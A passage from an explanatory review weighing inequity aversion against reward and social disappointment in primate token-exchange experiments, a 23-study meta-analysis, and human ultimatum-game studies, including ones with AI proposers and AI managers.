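An experimenter can also raise both animals' expectations and then treat them equally. In *Mechanisms Underlying the Response to Inequitable Outcomes in Chimpanzees, Pan Troglodytes* (Brosnan, Talbot and colleagues, 2010), the experimenter held up a grape before each exchange until the chimpanzee gestured towards it, then put it back and gave a piece of carrot in return for the token. The experimenter did this with both chimpanzees. The task, the partner's presence and the subject's carrot are the same as in the inequality condition, but neither animal gets a better reward than the other. Refusals in this condition therefore can't be due to inequity. More refusals when a partner actually gets the grape would suggest that the partner's reward matters.

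Bräuer and colleagues (2009) criticise this control because nobody holds up a grape in the inequality condition. Seeing a grape just before being asked for the token might make a chimpanzee more willing to hand the token over, because it expects a grape in return. That would reduce refusals in the control and exaggerate the effect of the partner. This is a serious concern for the 2010 experiment, in which the chimpanzees refused tokens much more often than food.

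The control also does not rule out social disappointment, because an experimenter who shows a grape and then hands over a carrot has treated both animals worse than she could have. In all the controls described so far, a person distributes the food. Engelmann and colleagues used a machine instead in some sessions.

### When the subject had the better food before

An animal's own history can also set its reference point. Oberliessen and Kalenscher describe a 2006 experiment in which Roma and colleagues offered one capuchin, the "model", either grapes or cucumber while a "witness" always got cucumber. The witness refused cucumber just as often whichever food the model received. But models that were used to grapes refused cucumber more often than the witnesses did.

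This is good evidence that a contrast effect can produce refusals, but not that it did so in the token-exchange experiment. Roma and colleagues gave the food away without a task, and the subjects in 2003 had received no grapes earlier in the session. Animals can still have received grapes in other sessions, though. In the 2010 chimpanzee experiment, each animal took both roles on different days, so an animal working for carrots might have earned 25 grapes from the same experimenter the day before. Brosnan and colleagues randomised the order, which spreads such histories across the conditions but doesn't remove them.

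The more direct solution is to vary the subject's history and the partner's reward separately. Hopper, Lambeth and colleagues (2014) did this in *Social comparison mediates chimpanzees’ responses to loss, not frustration*. They created a loss for chimpanzees through contrast with the animal's own rewards, through inequity, or through both.

### Eight conditions with 16 chimpanzees

Brosnan and colleagues combined several of these controls in 2010. They tested 10 male and six female chimpanzees in same-sex pairs, using grapes as the better food and carrots as the worse. Full containers of both foods stayed in the same place throughout, which answered Wynne's objection. The researchers wanted to compare individual expectations, which come from an animal's own experience, with social expectations, which come from what its partner gets.

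| Condition | Who exchanges a token | Subject gets | Partner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity, low value | Both | Carrot | Carrot |
| Equity, high value | Both | Grape | Grape |
| Food control | Both | Carrot, after seeing a grape | Carrot, after seeing a grape |
| Inequity | Both | Carrot | Grape |
| Gift | Neither | Carrot | Grape |
| Delay | Both | Grape, after 10 seconds | Grape, at once |
| Unequal effort, low value | Subject only | Carrot | Carrot |
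| Unequal effort, high value | Subject only | Grape | Grape |

Males refused more often in the inequity condition than when both animals got carrots (p = 0.005) or in the food control (p = 0.038). Females refused no more often in the inequity condition than when both got carrots, but more often in the food control than in the inequity condition (p = 0.042). Brosnan and colleagues concluded that males were more sensitive to social expectations and females to individual ones. Making the subject wait or excusing the partner from the task had no clear effect on either sex.

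The result for females is fragile. Only five females had different refusal rates in the food control and the inequity condition. All five refused more in the food control, but an exact test on five animals can't give a p-value below about 0.06, so the reported 0.042 must come from an approximation. Earlier primate studies had not reported a sex difference like this one. In Brosnan and de Waal's preliminary work with capuchins, only the females reacted to unequal rewards.

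The male result is stronger, and inequity aversion predicts this sort of difference, but it doesn't exclude reward disappointment. Brosnan and colleagues themselves describe the males' refusals as a response to violated expectations, set by the partner's outcome. The two conditions also may not have produced equally strong expectations. A chimpanzee in the food control could learn within a few exchanges that being shown a grape never led to getting one. In the inequity condition, it saw its partner receive a grape for every token exchanged.

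Chimpanzees that were earning grapes refused more often when the other animal got carrots than when it got grapes too (p = 0.008). This is hard to explain by disappointment, because they were already getting the best food available. It looks like advantageous inequity aversion, but Brosnan and colleagues also suggest that the chimpanzees may have feared retaliation. Most of these refusals involved the token, and only two animals ever turned down a grape. The pairs also shared a den, so one animal's refusals may have disturbed the other.

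### When there is no task

The gift condition keeps the unequal rewards but removes the exchange. Males refused less often in this condition than in the inequity condition (p = 0.005), and females rarely refused in either. *Inequity aversion in capuchins* (Schweinfurth and Call, 2021) reports the same pattern for capuchins, which don't respond to unequal food when they get it without effort. This matters for the results of Bräuer and colleagues (2006) and Roma and colleagues, because neither experiment included a task.

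Brosnan and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of the task. Animals that cooperate may benefit from comparing rewards for joint work but not from objecting to another's good luck. Alternatively, captive chimpanzees may be used to uneven handouts. At this facility, keepers gave dominant animals extra treats for not stealing from subordinates, so a chimpanzee would have had little reason to expect equal shares of free food. Because the second explanation also depends on expectations, an effect of the task doesn't favour inequity aversion over disappointment.

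An animal in an exchange task can refuse either the token or the food, but an animal given free food can refuse only the food. The chimpanzees mostly refused tokens, and their food refusals alone did not differ detectably across the eight conditions. Some of the gap between gift and exchange may therefore exist because the gift condition offered fewer ways to refuse.

### When refusing costs nothing

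In all these designs, an animal has to give up food to object, so a weak dislike of inequity might never show. Fletcher avoided this by letting capuchins choose between two containers that each gave the chooser one piece of food. One container also gave one piece to the monkey opposite, while the other gave that monkey three. In a control condition, the containers held the same food but there was no monkey opposite.

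Unlike the exchange task, this is a fair test of the Fehr and Schmidt model. The equal option is worth 1 to the chooser and the unequal one 1 − 2α, so any monkey with a positive α should prefer the equal option. The seven male capuchins that made choices picked it more often than chance when another monkey was present (p = 0.022), but not when the place opposite was empty. Six of the seven tended in this direction, but the result was individually significant for only one.

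Reward disappointment does not easily explain this result, because the chooser gets one piece of the same food whatever it does and never has a better reward to compare it with. Oberliessen and Kalenscher allow that watching another monkey eat three pieces could still raise the chooser's expectations. The choice is also ambiguous because the equal option gives the other monkey less, so a monkey that wanted its neighbour to have as little as possible would have chosen the same container.

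A preference that animals act on when they lose nothing by it may also be too weak to explain why they refuse food. McAuliffe, Chang and colleagues (2015), in *Capuchin monkeys, Cebus apella, show no evidence for inequity aversion*, found no sign of inequity aversion in capuchins when acting on it meant giving up food.

### A partner makes the food more noticeable

Even in an experiment that avoids the other flaws, disappointment rather than comparison with the partner could explain why subjects refuse more often when a partner eats the grape than when the grape goes to an empty cage. *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* points out that watching a partner eat a grape can draw more of the subject's attention to the grape. The cucumber might then seem worse by comparison, even if the subject doesn't care who has the grape. The meta-analysis, which pools data from 23 of these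 studies, therefore treats every condition in which a partner gets better food as one that may also cause disappointment.

Oberliessen and Kalenscher argue that unavailable food can be more salient when there is no partner. In choice tasks like Fletcher's, a partner quickly eats its food, while food in an empty compartment stays on display. If the sight of unavailable food were driving the animals' choices, the effect should be stronger without a partner, and it isn't. This defence of the choice tasks is reasonable, but it assumes that the time food spends on display matters more than the sight of another animal eating it.

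The argument also doesn't account for expectations. Unlike a grape in an empty cage, a partner's trade is evidence to the subject that tokens can be exchanged for grapes. If the subject refuses more often when a partner is present, the cause could therefore be inequity aversion, greater attention to the grape or a higher expectation of getting one. *Inequity aversion in dogs* describes food expectation as difficult to rule out in animals generally. Finding no difference in refusals between a partner and an empty cage is more informative. It counts against social comparison, unless something about the empty cage, such as a growing pile of grapes, raises refusals by the same amount.

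## What did the controlled animal studies find?

Three experiments with apes and monkeys replaced the person who hands out the food with a machine. Chimpanzees and long-tailed macaques refused poor food far more often from a person than from a machine, and seeing a partner get better food did not make them refuse more. Bonobos refused more when a partner was doing better, but only when the machine handed out the food. A meta-analysis of 23 studies found that animals refuse poor food more often when someone handles or eats better food in front of them, but that whether a partner gets the better food makes no detectable difference.

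### Replacing the experimenter with a machine

If an animal refuses poor food because a person could have treated it better, it should accept the same food from a machine, which can't choose what to give. Engelmann and colleagues tested this with nine chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo. An apparatus held one piece of preferred food and one of less-preferred food. The chimpanzee started each trial by pulling a tool out of a slot. One piece of food then moved to a table behind a window, and the other went into a trap. If the chimpanzee pushed the tool into a second hole, the window opened and it could eat the food.

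The preferred food always went to the table in the next compartment, which held either a partner or nobody. About 10 seconds later, the subject's table received the less-preferred food. In the human condition, an experimenter moved the food by hand. In the machine condition, the apparatus dropped the food into place when the experimenter pulled ropes from outside the room. Each chimpanzee experienced only one of these conditions, in two sessions of 24 trials with a partner and two without.

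Keeping or discarding the tool for 30 seconds instead of using it counted as a refusal. The chimpanzee could also put the tool into a separate opt-out apparatus, which always contained less-preferred food. This let it decline the distributor's offer and still get food.

The table shows where each explanation predicts more refusals, and what the chimpanzees did.

| Condition | Inequity aversion | Food expectation | Social disappointment | Chimpanzees' refusals |
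|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, partner present | More | Same in all four | More | Second most |
| Human, no partner | Fewer | Same in all four | More | Most |
| Machine, partner present | More | Same in all four | Fewer | Almost none |
| Machine, no partner | Fewer | Same in all four | Fewer | Almost none |

The predictions in the food expectation column are based on the assumption that a chimpanzee expects the preferred food whenever that food is visible, and it was always visible. If a chimpanzee instead expects more after watching a partner get the preferred food, food expectation and inequity aversion lead to the same predictions.

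The chimpanzees refused in 26.1% of trials with the experimenter and 2.4% with the machine. Having a partner present did not increase refusals. With the experimenter, they refused more often when there was no partner (p < 0.001), and with the machine the partner made no detectable difference (p = 0.84). A contrast effect doesn't explain this pattern either, because both groups had received the preferred food during familiarisation, just before the test, and so should have refused about equally.

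The social disappointment hypothesis predicted the effect of the distributor, but not that chimpanzees would refuse food most often when alone with the experimenter. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that seeing another chimpanzee eat creates competition for food, which makes it harder to resist taking whatever is available. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

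### Weak points of the chimpanzee experiment

With only nine chimpanzees split between two groups, one group had at most four, so one or two unusually fussy animals could have produced much of the difference. There are at most 126 ways to divide nine animals into two groups of a given size, so a test based only on which animals were in which group couldn't give a p-value below about 0.008. Some of the reported p-values for the difference between human and machine are below 0.001, but these depend on the assumptions of a statistical model that treats the trials as further evidence.

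The experiment also had no condition in which both chimpanzees got the less-preferred food, so it can't show whether these animals refused more under unequal rewards than under equal ones. Engelmann and colleagues point out that the refusal rate with the experimenter was almost identical to the rate in the unequal condition of Brosnan and others' 2005 chimpanzee experiment, which suggests that both teams were studying the same behaviour.

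The opt-out results are harder to reconcile with social disappointment. A chimpanzee that objected to its treatment could have used the opt-out without losing any food, but neither the distributor nor the partner detectably affected how often the chimpanzees chose it (p = 0.26). It's odd that they would ignore this option and object in a way that lost them food. Perhaps they didn't see the opt-out as an alternative, since it held the same poor food.

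Finally, the experimenter was in the room in the human condition but outside it in the machine condition, so the conditions differed in more than who was responsible for the food. People feed these chimpanzees every day. If a person's presence led them to expect better food, their refusals could be ordinary reward disappointment. The familiarisation sessions probably made the two groups' expectations more alike, but nobody measured what the chimpanzees expected.

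### Could refusing be a way to influence people?

Guillaume Dezecache, who studies wild chimpanzees, raised another possibility in the comments on ICCI's *Do chimpanzees really care about equity?* (2017), a blog post about the experiment. Captive chimpanzees have probably learned that they can change what people do but not what machines do. So they may refuse food from a person to get better food later, but accept it from a machine.

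Engelmann and colleagues had considered this in their paper, and argued that chimpanzees trying to change the experimenter's behaviour would protest openly, which these chimpanzees rarely did. Active refusals, such as throwing the tool out of the room, occurred in under 2% of trials, and displays such as foot stomping or hitting the apparatus in about 5%. The chimpanzees mostly moved away with the tool or dropped it and sat in a corner. In his reply to Dezecache, Engelmann added that the Leipzig chimpanzees beg when they want a particular piece of food, and that none did so in this experiment.

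Dezecache was not convinced by the lack of protest, because the chimpanzees might have been waiting for another opportunity. He predicted that they would start to protest only in the last trials, once they realised that they would never get the better food. Refusals showed no clear trend across trials (p = 0.27) or sessions (p = 0.18), which does not support his suggestion, but the analysis covered all refusals and not open protest in particular.

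The chimpanzees didn't beg, which is good evidence that they weren't trying to get the better food immediately, but weaker evidence that they weren't sending a longer-term signal. In the same ICCI discussion, Engelmann suggests that an animal showing social disappointment tells its partner "I am not happy with how she is treating me" and may be threatening to stop cooperating. The two readings are therefore close. In both, the chimpanzee refuses because a person is responsible for the food, regardless of what its neighbour gets.

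### Long-tailed macaques

Titchener and colleagues repeated the design with 12 long-tailed macaques. When a monkey pulled a lever, a conveyor belt brought its food within reach for two seconds. For seven of the monkeys, a familiar person took the food from a container and placed it on the belt, while for the other five a machine dropped it there.

When a person was the distributor, the median refusal rate per session was 16.7% with a partner present and 25% with the monkey alone. When a machine was the distributor, the medians were 0% and 4.2%. As with the chimpanzees, refusals depended mainly on the distributor, and the partner's presence, if anything, reduced them.

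The statistical tests were less clear than these figures. The model that matched the chimpanzee analysis included an interaction between distributor and partner, which fell just short of significance (p = 0.075). Without the interaction, the distributor had a significant effect (p = 0.003) and the partner did not (p = 0.23). Session order also mattered. Monkeys that started with a partner refused 16.7% of the time on average, compared with 0% for those that started alone (p = 0.001).

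Titchener and colleagues then added the condition that was missing from the chimpanzee experiment. Ten of the macaques had four more sessions in which the partner got the same poor food as the subject. The better food was still on display, and the person could have given it to the subject, so if social disappointment caused refusals, the macaques should have refused more often with the person than with the machine. Instead, refusals were close to zero with both (p = 0.98).

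Inequity aversion correctly predicts no refusals under equal treatment, but it can't explain why the macaques refused most when they were alone with the person. Titchener and colleagues point to a small difference in what the person did. In the earlier sessions she reached into the container of better food and sent that food to the partner or to an empty compartment, whereas in the equal condition she reached only for the poor food. If this difference mattered, the macaques refused when a person handed out better food in front of them and then gave them something worse, whether or not another monkey received the better food. That would be a narrower form of social disappointment than the original, which requires only that the person could have given them better food.

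But the equal condition always came last. By then, the macaques had gone through up to eight sessions in which they never received the better food, and they may have stopped expecting it.

The macaques also pulled the lever faster when a partner was present, taking a median of 2.26 seconds compared with 3.4 seconds alone. Titchener and colleagues take this as a sign that another monkey's presence increases competition for food or stimulates eating, which would also explain why refusals didn't rise. They conclude that both this effect and social disappointment influenced the macaques' behaviour. They also noticed a likely contrast effect in the partner, which wasn't a subject. It was used to the better food and was extremely difficult to motivate once it got the same poor food as the other monkeys.

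### Bonobos

*Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* (Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with six bonobos at Leipzig Zoo. The first repeated a token-exchange experiment in which Bräuer and colleagues (2009) had found no inequity aversion when they analysed bonobos, chimpanzees and orangutans together. Radovanović and colleagues combined their results with the earlier data for bonobos alone, which gave them nine animals and 2,027 trials. The odds that a bonobo would hand back its token were 3.25 times higher when its partner got the same poor food than when the partner got something better.

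The effect appeared in both datasets separately, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one set of sessions. The statistical model accounted for differences between bonobos in how often they refused, but not in how strongly they reacted to unequal rewards. With so few animals, this omission can make the result look more certain than it is. The study also had no condition in which the better food went to an empty cage, so it can't separate inequity aversion from reward disappointment.

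In the second study, Radovanović and colleagues used the chimpanzee apparatus, with three bonobos in the human condition and three in the machine condition. The bonobos refused in 45 of 501 trials. They refused significantly more often when the machine distributed the food and a partner was present than in any of the other three conditions, which is the opposite of what social disappointment predicts.

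The Max Planck Society's press release *Bonobos react negatively to inequity* (2025) presents this as ruling out disappointment in the experimenter. Even if it does, reward disappointment remains a possible explanation. A bonobo could see that inserting a tool earned the better food only when a partner was present, so it might have expected more in that condition.

Neither explanation accounts for the results with the human distributor. Both predict that a partner should increase refusals there too, as in the first study, but this didn't happen. Radovanović and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation, but speculate that bonobos may be more docile with people than chimpanzees are, or less inclined to think that a person might change their behaviour. They suggest an experiment in which a person prepares the rewards but leaves before the bonobo receives them. This would also help explain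 the chimpanzee results, because an animal that refuses rewards to influence a person has little reason to refuse them after the person has gone.

The study is too small to overturn the chimpanzee result. The effect of a partner in the machine condition rests on three bonobos, and even if all three refused more with a partner present, three animals would change in the same direction by chance one time in four. All three did their partner sessions first, because the researchers had run the sessions without a partner incorrectly, leaving the food next door on its platforms, and had to repeat them at the end. The flawed sessions gave similar results, which is reassuring, but they came from the same animals.

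### Combining 23 studies

Small samples are a problem throughout this literature, so Oded Ritov and three colleagues collected the original trial-by-trial data from as many studies as they could for *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, published in December 2024. They found 30 eligible studies and analysed 23, which covered 18 species, 302 animals and 60,430 observations. Twenty of the 23 used token exchange. Ritov's co-authors included Engelmann, who had proposed the social disappointment explanation. Brosnan, who holds the opposing view, contributed data and commented on an earlier version of the paper.

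Ritov and colleagues classified every condition in two ways:

- An inequity condition was one in which a partner was present and got a better reward, or the same reward for less effort.
- A disappointment condition was one in which the experimenter handled better food than the subject was getting, or a partner ate such food after a machine had dispensed it.

A grape given to a partner counted as both inequity and disappointment, while a grape that the experimenter put in an empty cage, or held up and then withheld, counted only as disappointment. A grape that stayed in its bucket counted as neither. "Disappointment" here refers to what the animal saw, because none of the studies measured expectations directly. The category could also include contrast effects from seeing better food.

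The researchers then fitted three models of how the conditions affect the chance of a refusal. In each model, the effect could vary between species, studies and individual animals.

| Model | Comparison | Status | Studies and animals | Coefficient (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inequity conditions with all others | Pre-registered | 23 and 302 | 0.257 (−0.029 to 0.543) | 0.09 |
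| 2 | Disappointment conditions with all others | Exploratory | 23 and 302 | 0.513 (0.108 to 0.955) | 0.03 |
| 3 | Inequity with disappointment alone | Exploratory | 17 and 244 | −0.001 (−0.392 to 0.347) | 0.99 |

A coefficient of 0 means the condition has no effect, and a positive coefficient means more refusals. The coefficients are on a logarithmic scale. For example, if an animal would otherwise refuse 10% of the time, a coefficient of 0.257 corresponds to a refusal rate of about 13%, and 0.513 to about 16%.

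The researchers specified Model 1, their main test, before they collected the data. They found no significant effect of inequity, though the estimate was positive and the interval only just included zero. The test could also understate the effect, because it compares inequity with every other condition, including those in which a grape went to an empty cage. If those conditions also cause refusals, they raise the baseline.

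A positive coefficient in Model 2 does not by itself show that disappointment causes refusals, because animals that reacted only to a partner's reward could also produce one.

Model 3 is therefore the most informative. It includes only conditions in which better food was prominent, and tests whether animals refused more when a partner was also treated better. The estimated effect is almost exactly zero, as reward disappointment and social disappointment both predict. But the interval is wide, and at its upper end a refusal rate of 10% would rise to about 14%, so a modest effect of inequity is still possible. The model was also exploratory, and it relies on empty-cage and withheld-food controls, which can raise or lower refusals.

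Results for individual species were less certain. For chimpanzees, the estimated effect of inequity in Model 1 was slightly negative (−0.075, p = 0.81). For capuchins, it was positive but not significant (0.375, p = 0.29). The capuchin estimate was almost as large in Model 3 (0.332, p = 0.29), which included only three capuchin studies and 30 animals. The data are too sparse to settle whether capuchins, whose behaviour started the debate, respond to a partner's reward.

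The meta-analysis also could not determine which kind of disappointment was involved. When a person hands out grapes and cucumber, an animal may be reacting to the food or to the person. Only the chimpanzee and macaque experiments compared food given by a person with food given by a machine, so the direct evidence for social disappointment comes from 21 animals. Ritov and colleagues also could not test for contrast effects from an animal's own earlier rewards, because their dataset did not include those rewards.

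### The case for inequity aversion in animals

Brosnan and de Waal (2014) argue in *Evolution of responses to (un)fairness* that protest at getting less than a partner is widespread among species that cooperate with animals other than relatives and mates. Their evolutionary explanation is that an animal that notices it is doing badly out of a partnership can look for a better partner. If they are right, pooling many species could hide a real effect in the cooperative ones. Ritov and colleagues answer that they also analysed the species that earlier studies had reported as inequity-averse, all of which are cooperative, and again found no significant effect (0.200, p = 0.25).

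Defenders also argue that inequity aversion appears only under certain conditions. Frans de Waal told Schweinfurth and Call that animals may need to sit side by side rather than face to face. Most positive results with capuchins come from side-by-side arrangements, but three studies found inequity aversion with the monkeys facing each other. The Leipzig chimpanzees sat side by side and had to work for their food, as Brosnan and de Waal recommend, but didn't refuse more often when a partner was present. Ritov and colleagues also question how closely sitting side by side corresponds to anything in natural cooperation.

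Relationships and sex may also affect how animals react to unequal rewards. In the 2005 experiment, chimpanzees that had lived together longer reacted less strongly, and Radovanović and colleagues found that bonobos refused unequal rewards less often when paired with a frequent grooming partner. But the bonobo result was unstable, and their simulations showed that the study had only a 28% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The evidence on sex is contradictory, as Hopper and colleagues found in 2014 that inequity affected only female chimpanzees, the reverse of the 2010 result.

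Ritov and colleagues did not try to test all these factors, which they say would take an unfeasibly large dataset. That is fair, but inequity aversion could still be real and depend on circumstances. Its defenders need to specify those circumstances in advance, since with enough subgroups, one will usually show an effect by chance.

Schweinfurth and Call come closest to such a prediction. They reviewed 17 capuchin studies and found that, among experiments in which the monkeys had to work, nine found inequity aversion and six didn't. Results tended to be consistent within a laboratory. Laboratories that found inequity aversion generally gave their monkeys plenty of food before or after testing, while the others kept to stricter feeding times. Capuchins may therefore refuse cucumber only when they are well fed.

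This idea is testable, though it rests on information from only five facilities. It also doesn't favour inequity aversion over disappointment. Ritov and colleagues point out that hunger should suppress refusals caused by either one, so hunger can't explain why their data show an effect of disappointment and none of inequity.

The strongest remaining support comes from tasks outside the meta-analysis. According to Schweinfurth and Call, four of five capuchin datasets from pulling tasks, in which a monkey decides how to distribute food, showed inequity aversion. Several of these concern advantageous inequity aversion, which is aversion to receiving more than a partner, and the results are sensitive to experimental conditions. In one experiment, capuchins preferred an equal split to one that favoured them over a subordinate, but not when a screen hid the other monkey. A follow-up found the preference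 only when both monkeys had helped to obtain the food.

*Exploring the Cognitive Capacities of Japanese Macaques in a Cooperation Game* measured agitation instead of refusals in pairs of macaques that worked together for food. With their own reward held constant, the macaques showed more stress-related and aggressive behaviour after their partner got a larger reward than after their partner got an equal or smaller one. However, the larger reward was visible, and according to the paper, the macaques might have expected to get it.

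Later work has not resolved the disagreement. A 2025 paper on capuchins, *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing*, describes findings on inequity aversion as varying, partly with apparently minor details of the experiment or housing. It contrasts this with reciprocal food sharing, which capuchins have shown consistently in repeated experiments.

Radovanović and colleagues suggest that refusals may be rare in exchange tasks because refusing doesn't improve the animal's situation. They recommend ultimatum games instead, but the existing evidence from those games gives little support for inequity aversion. Jensen, Call and Tomasello concluded in 2007 that chimpanzees act as rational maximisers in an ultimatum game, and Kaiser and colleagues concluded in 2012 that chimpanzees and bonobos playing one are insensitive to unfairness.

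## How do experiments on people separate inequality from expectation?

Experimenters can tell people what offers to expect, which changes their expectations without changing the actual offer or the counterpart's share. People refuse more low offers when they were expecting high ones, which a fixed aversion to unequal splits can't explain. But they refuse far less often when refusing doesn't stop the proposer from keeping the money, and in several experiments they object more when a peer gets the better deal. Expectation alone doesn't easily explain either result.

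### Changing what people expect

Alan Sanfey published the basic experiment in 2009, and *Expect the Worst! Expectations and Social Interactive Decision Making* (Giorgetta, Grecucci and colleagues, 2021) describes it. Sanfey told one group of responders that proposers typically make equal offers, told another that offers are typically unequal, and told a third nothing. All three groups then received the same set of offers. The group that expected equal offers rejected significantly more of them than the other two did.

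Giorgetta and colleagues repeated the experiment with 38 students, giving each student both expectations. The students played 20 rounds with proposers who supposedly tended to offer 4 or 5 euros out of 10, and 20 rounds with proposers who supposedly tended to offer 1 or 2. The actual offers were the same in both blocks, and half the students started with each block. The students refused a greater proportion of unfair offers from the supposedly generous proposers. Because each student played both blocks, the effect can't come from one group happening to contain people who dislike inequality more.

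Vavra and colleagues varied both the average offer people expected and how widely they expected offers to differ. Their 62 participants each played 180 rounds over 20 euros, 45 with each of four supposed groups of proposers. A histogram showed what each group had supposedly offered in an earlier experiment. The four histograms combined a high or low mean with a high or low variance. The group changed every five rounds, and its histogram stayed on the screen with an arrow marking the current offer, so participants didn't have to remember the histogram.

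For each group, 30 of the 45 offers matched the histogram, and the other 15 were random draws from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 euros. This was a compromise, because participants might have noticed that the histograms predicted nothing if every group had made the same offers. If the offers had matched the histograms perfectly, none would have departed from expectation. But participants did get better offers from the generous groups, so a contrast effect from recent offers could account for some of the difference. Sanfey's experiment and the one by Giorgetta and colleagues avoid this problem by using identical offers.

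The mean of the histogram moved the acceptance threshold, so participants were more likely to refuse an offer such as 5 euros from a group with a high mean. The variance changed how steeply acceptance rose with the size of the offer. When participants expected offers to vary widely, they accepted more of the very low ones, as if applying their threshold less strictly. This effect was clear only for groups with a high mean.

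### How many people respond to expectations?

Vavra and colleagues also classified each participant. Seven of the 62 (11%) accepted every offer. For each of the other 55, the researchers fitted two statistical models of the probability of acceptance. The simpler model used only the size of the offer, which is all that matters to an inequity-averse responder when the pot is always 20 euros. The larger model added the mean and variance of the histogram and all interactions among the three variables. It fitted significantly better for 31 people (50%), whom the researchers classified as following the expectation model. They couldn't distinguish the remaining 24 (39%) from inequity-averse responders.

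This test was conservative because the larger model had six extra parameters. Extra parameters always improve the fit a little, even when they describe nothing real, so a larger improvement is needed when there are more of them. The deviance (a measure of how badly a model fits) has to fall by more than 12.59 with six extra parameters, compared with 3.84 with one. Suppose someone responded to the mean of the histogram but ignored the variance, and allowing for this reduced the deviance by 8. A test for the mean alone would detect the effect, but under this test the person would be counted among the 39%.

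The 39% therefore probably includes people who did respond to expectations, and it isn't an estimate of how many people are inequity-averse. The 50% also doesn't consist only of people who ignore the proposer's share. The pot never changed, so the experiment couldn't show whether someone who responded to the histograms also cared about the split. The test was lenient in that it counted any systematic effect of the histograms, even refusing more offers after expecting less. But if nobody had responded to the histograms, only about three of the 55 people would have passed by chance.

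The histograms may have changed something besides the forecast. A low offer from a group that usually gives a lot could look like a deliberate slight, which would make the refusal closer to social disappointment. Vavra and colleagues treat the average expected offer as a social norm that depends on the context. Their results are strong evidence that information about likely offers affects whether people refuse, but weaker evidence that people refuse because they are getting less money than they forecast.

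Another approach is to ask people for their own forecasts. Azar, Lahav and Voslinsky (2015), in *Beliefs and social behavior in a multi-period ultimatum game*, had 34 responders predict each offer over five rounds. Responders were more likely to refuse when they had predicted a higher offer. This method avoids the artificial histograms but leaves the cause of refusals uncertain, because someone who thinks an equal split is right may both expect one and refuse anything less. Azar and colleagues did not pay responders for accurate predictions because they worried that people might treat the payment as compensation and so become more willing to refuse offers below their forecast.

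### Changing who makes the offer

In 1995, Sally Blount tested whether the source of an offer matters by comparing splits chosen by a self-interested proposer with splits chosen by a random device. In both cases, another person would get the rest of the money. Responders were willing to accept less when the device had chosen, so they objected partly to the proposer's choice.

In a 2003 experiment by Sanfey and others, responders refused unequal offers more often from a person than from a computer, as McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues (2013) report in *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children*. This comparison is harder to interpret than Blount's because, with the computer, no person chose the split and no person would receive the larger share. Either difference could have reduced refusals.

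People's refusals of the computer's offers are more informative. Responders turned down many of these offers, although no other person stood to get more than they did. Neither inequity aversion towards another person nor a wish to punish one can explain this. The expectation formula predicts it, but habit would also explain it if people carried over a rule from their rounds with human proposers.

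Recent experiments use AI systems as counterparts. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had 78 people bargain over 100 points, either with each other or with GPT-5.4. A responder who refused the opening offer could make a counteroffer, but would then keep only 40% of their agreed share. One group played against an AI whose points went to nobody, and another against an AI whose points could determine a participant's pay. The table shows how often people accepted opening offers below 50 points.

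| Proposer | Offers below 50 | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 102 | 85.3% |
| AI, points go to nobody | 129 | 86.0% |
| AI, points may go to a person | 126 | 97.6% |

People did not refuse less often when the AI's points went to nobody, or more often when a person might benefit. Both would be expected if they refused because they disliked getting less than another person. The refusals were also not just haggling, because every time a responder refused an opening offer from the AI whose points went to nobody, their own counteroffer would have left them with less than they had turned down.

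Fu and colleagues suggest that people accepted more offers in the last condition to avoid hurting the human beneficiary. That is plausible, but participants were never told about another beneficiary, only that their own pay might depend on the AI's earnings. Some may have accepted because they thought the AI's points could come back to them. The statistical test also treated every decision as independent, although each person made about five, which overstates the certainty of the result.

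Other experiments with AI counterparts have produced different results. Fu and colleagues review a repeated ultimatum game in which Borthakur and others (2025) found that people rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from humans. Replacing a human proposer with an AI can change both what people expect and whom they hold responsible, so these comparisons need a measure of expectations. Fu and colleagues surveyed participants' beliefs before and after their own game and concluded that beliefs were probably not the main cause of their results.

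Work under an AI manager raises the same question. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) had 382 people do repeated production tasks in the video game Minecraft under a human manager, an AI manager or both. The AI manager gave lower performance ratings and reduced wages by 40% without harming workers' motivation or sense of fairness. Dong and colleagues attribute this to workers reacting less emotionally when an AI evaluates them.

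This looks like social disappointment, since the workers tolerated treatment from an AI that they might have resented from a person. Reward disappointment could also explain it if workers expected lower pay from the AI. Because the wages followed performance ratings, workers who trusted the AI's judgement may have concluded they deserved less. The experiment measured motivation rather than refusals, so it doesn't show whether people would accept a worse deal from an AI when they could turn it down.

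### Telling people what others were offered

In the 1990s, Marc Knez and Colin Camerer ran ultimatum games in which one proposer made offers to two responders. Some responders demanded more when the other responder had a better offer. Bohnet and Zeckhauser, and Ho and Su, in the experiments described earlier, also found that people became less willing to accept a given offer when their peers were doing better. These researchers attributed the effect to people comparing themselves with their peers.

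But learning about a peer's offer also changes what a responder expects. If a proposer has just given someone else half, the next responder has reason to expect half too. Bräuer and colleagues made the same argument about apes that watch another ape receive good food.

The experiments on expectation rely on this effect. Vavra and colleagues raised and lowered expectations by showing people what the same proposers had offered to others. Bohnet and Zeckhauser gave responders almost the same information about their peers when they told them the average offer. Vavra and colleagues attribute the result to expectations and Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute it to social comparison, but neither design can show which explanation is right.

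The same doubt applies to Ho and Su's estimate of how much responders care about comparison with a peer. If learning of the first responder's offer leads the second to expect more, and the second then refuses out of disappointment, the model treats the refusal as concern about the peer.

Experimenters could show responders their own offer before telling them what a peer got, so that this information couldn't affect what they had expected to be offered. If responders then refused more often, that would be better evidence that they were comparing themselves with the peer, although the information might still change what they regard as a normal offer.

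### Letting the proposer keep the money

Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick found in 1995 that responders hardly ever refused offers in an impunity game. But the proposers knew that a refusal would cost them nothing, so they could make more unfair offers than in the ultimatum game. Responders could learn to expect those offers and might have accepted them for that reason.

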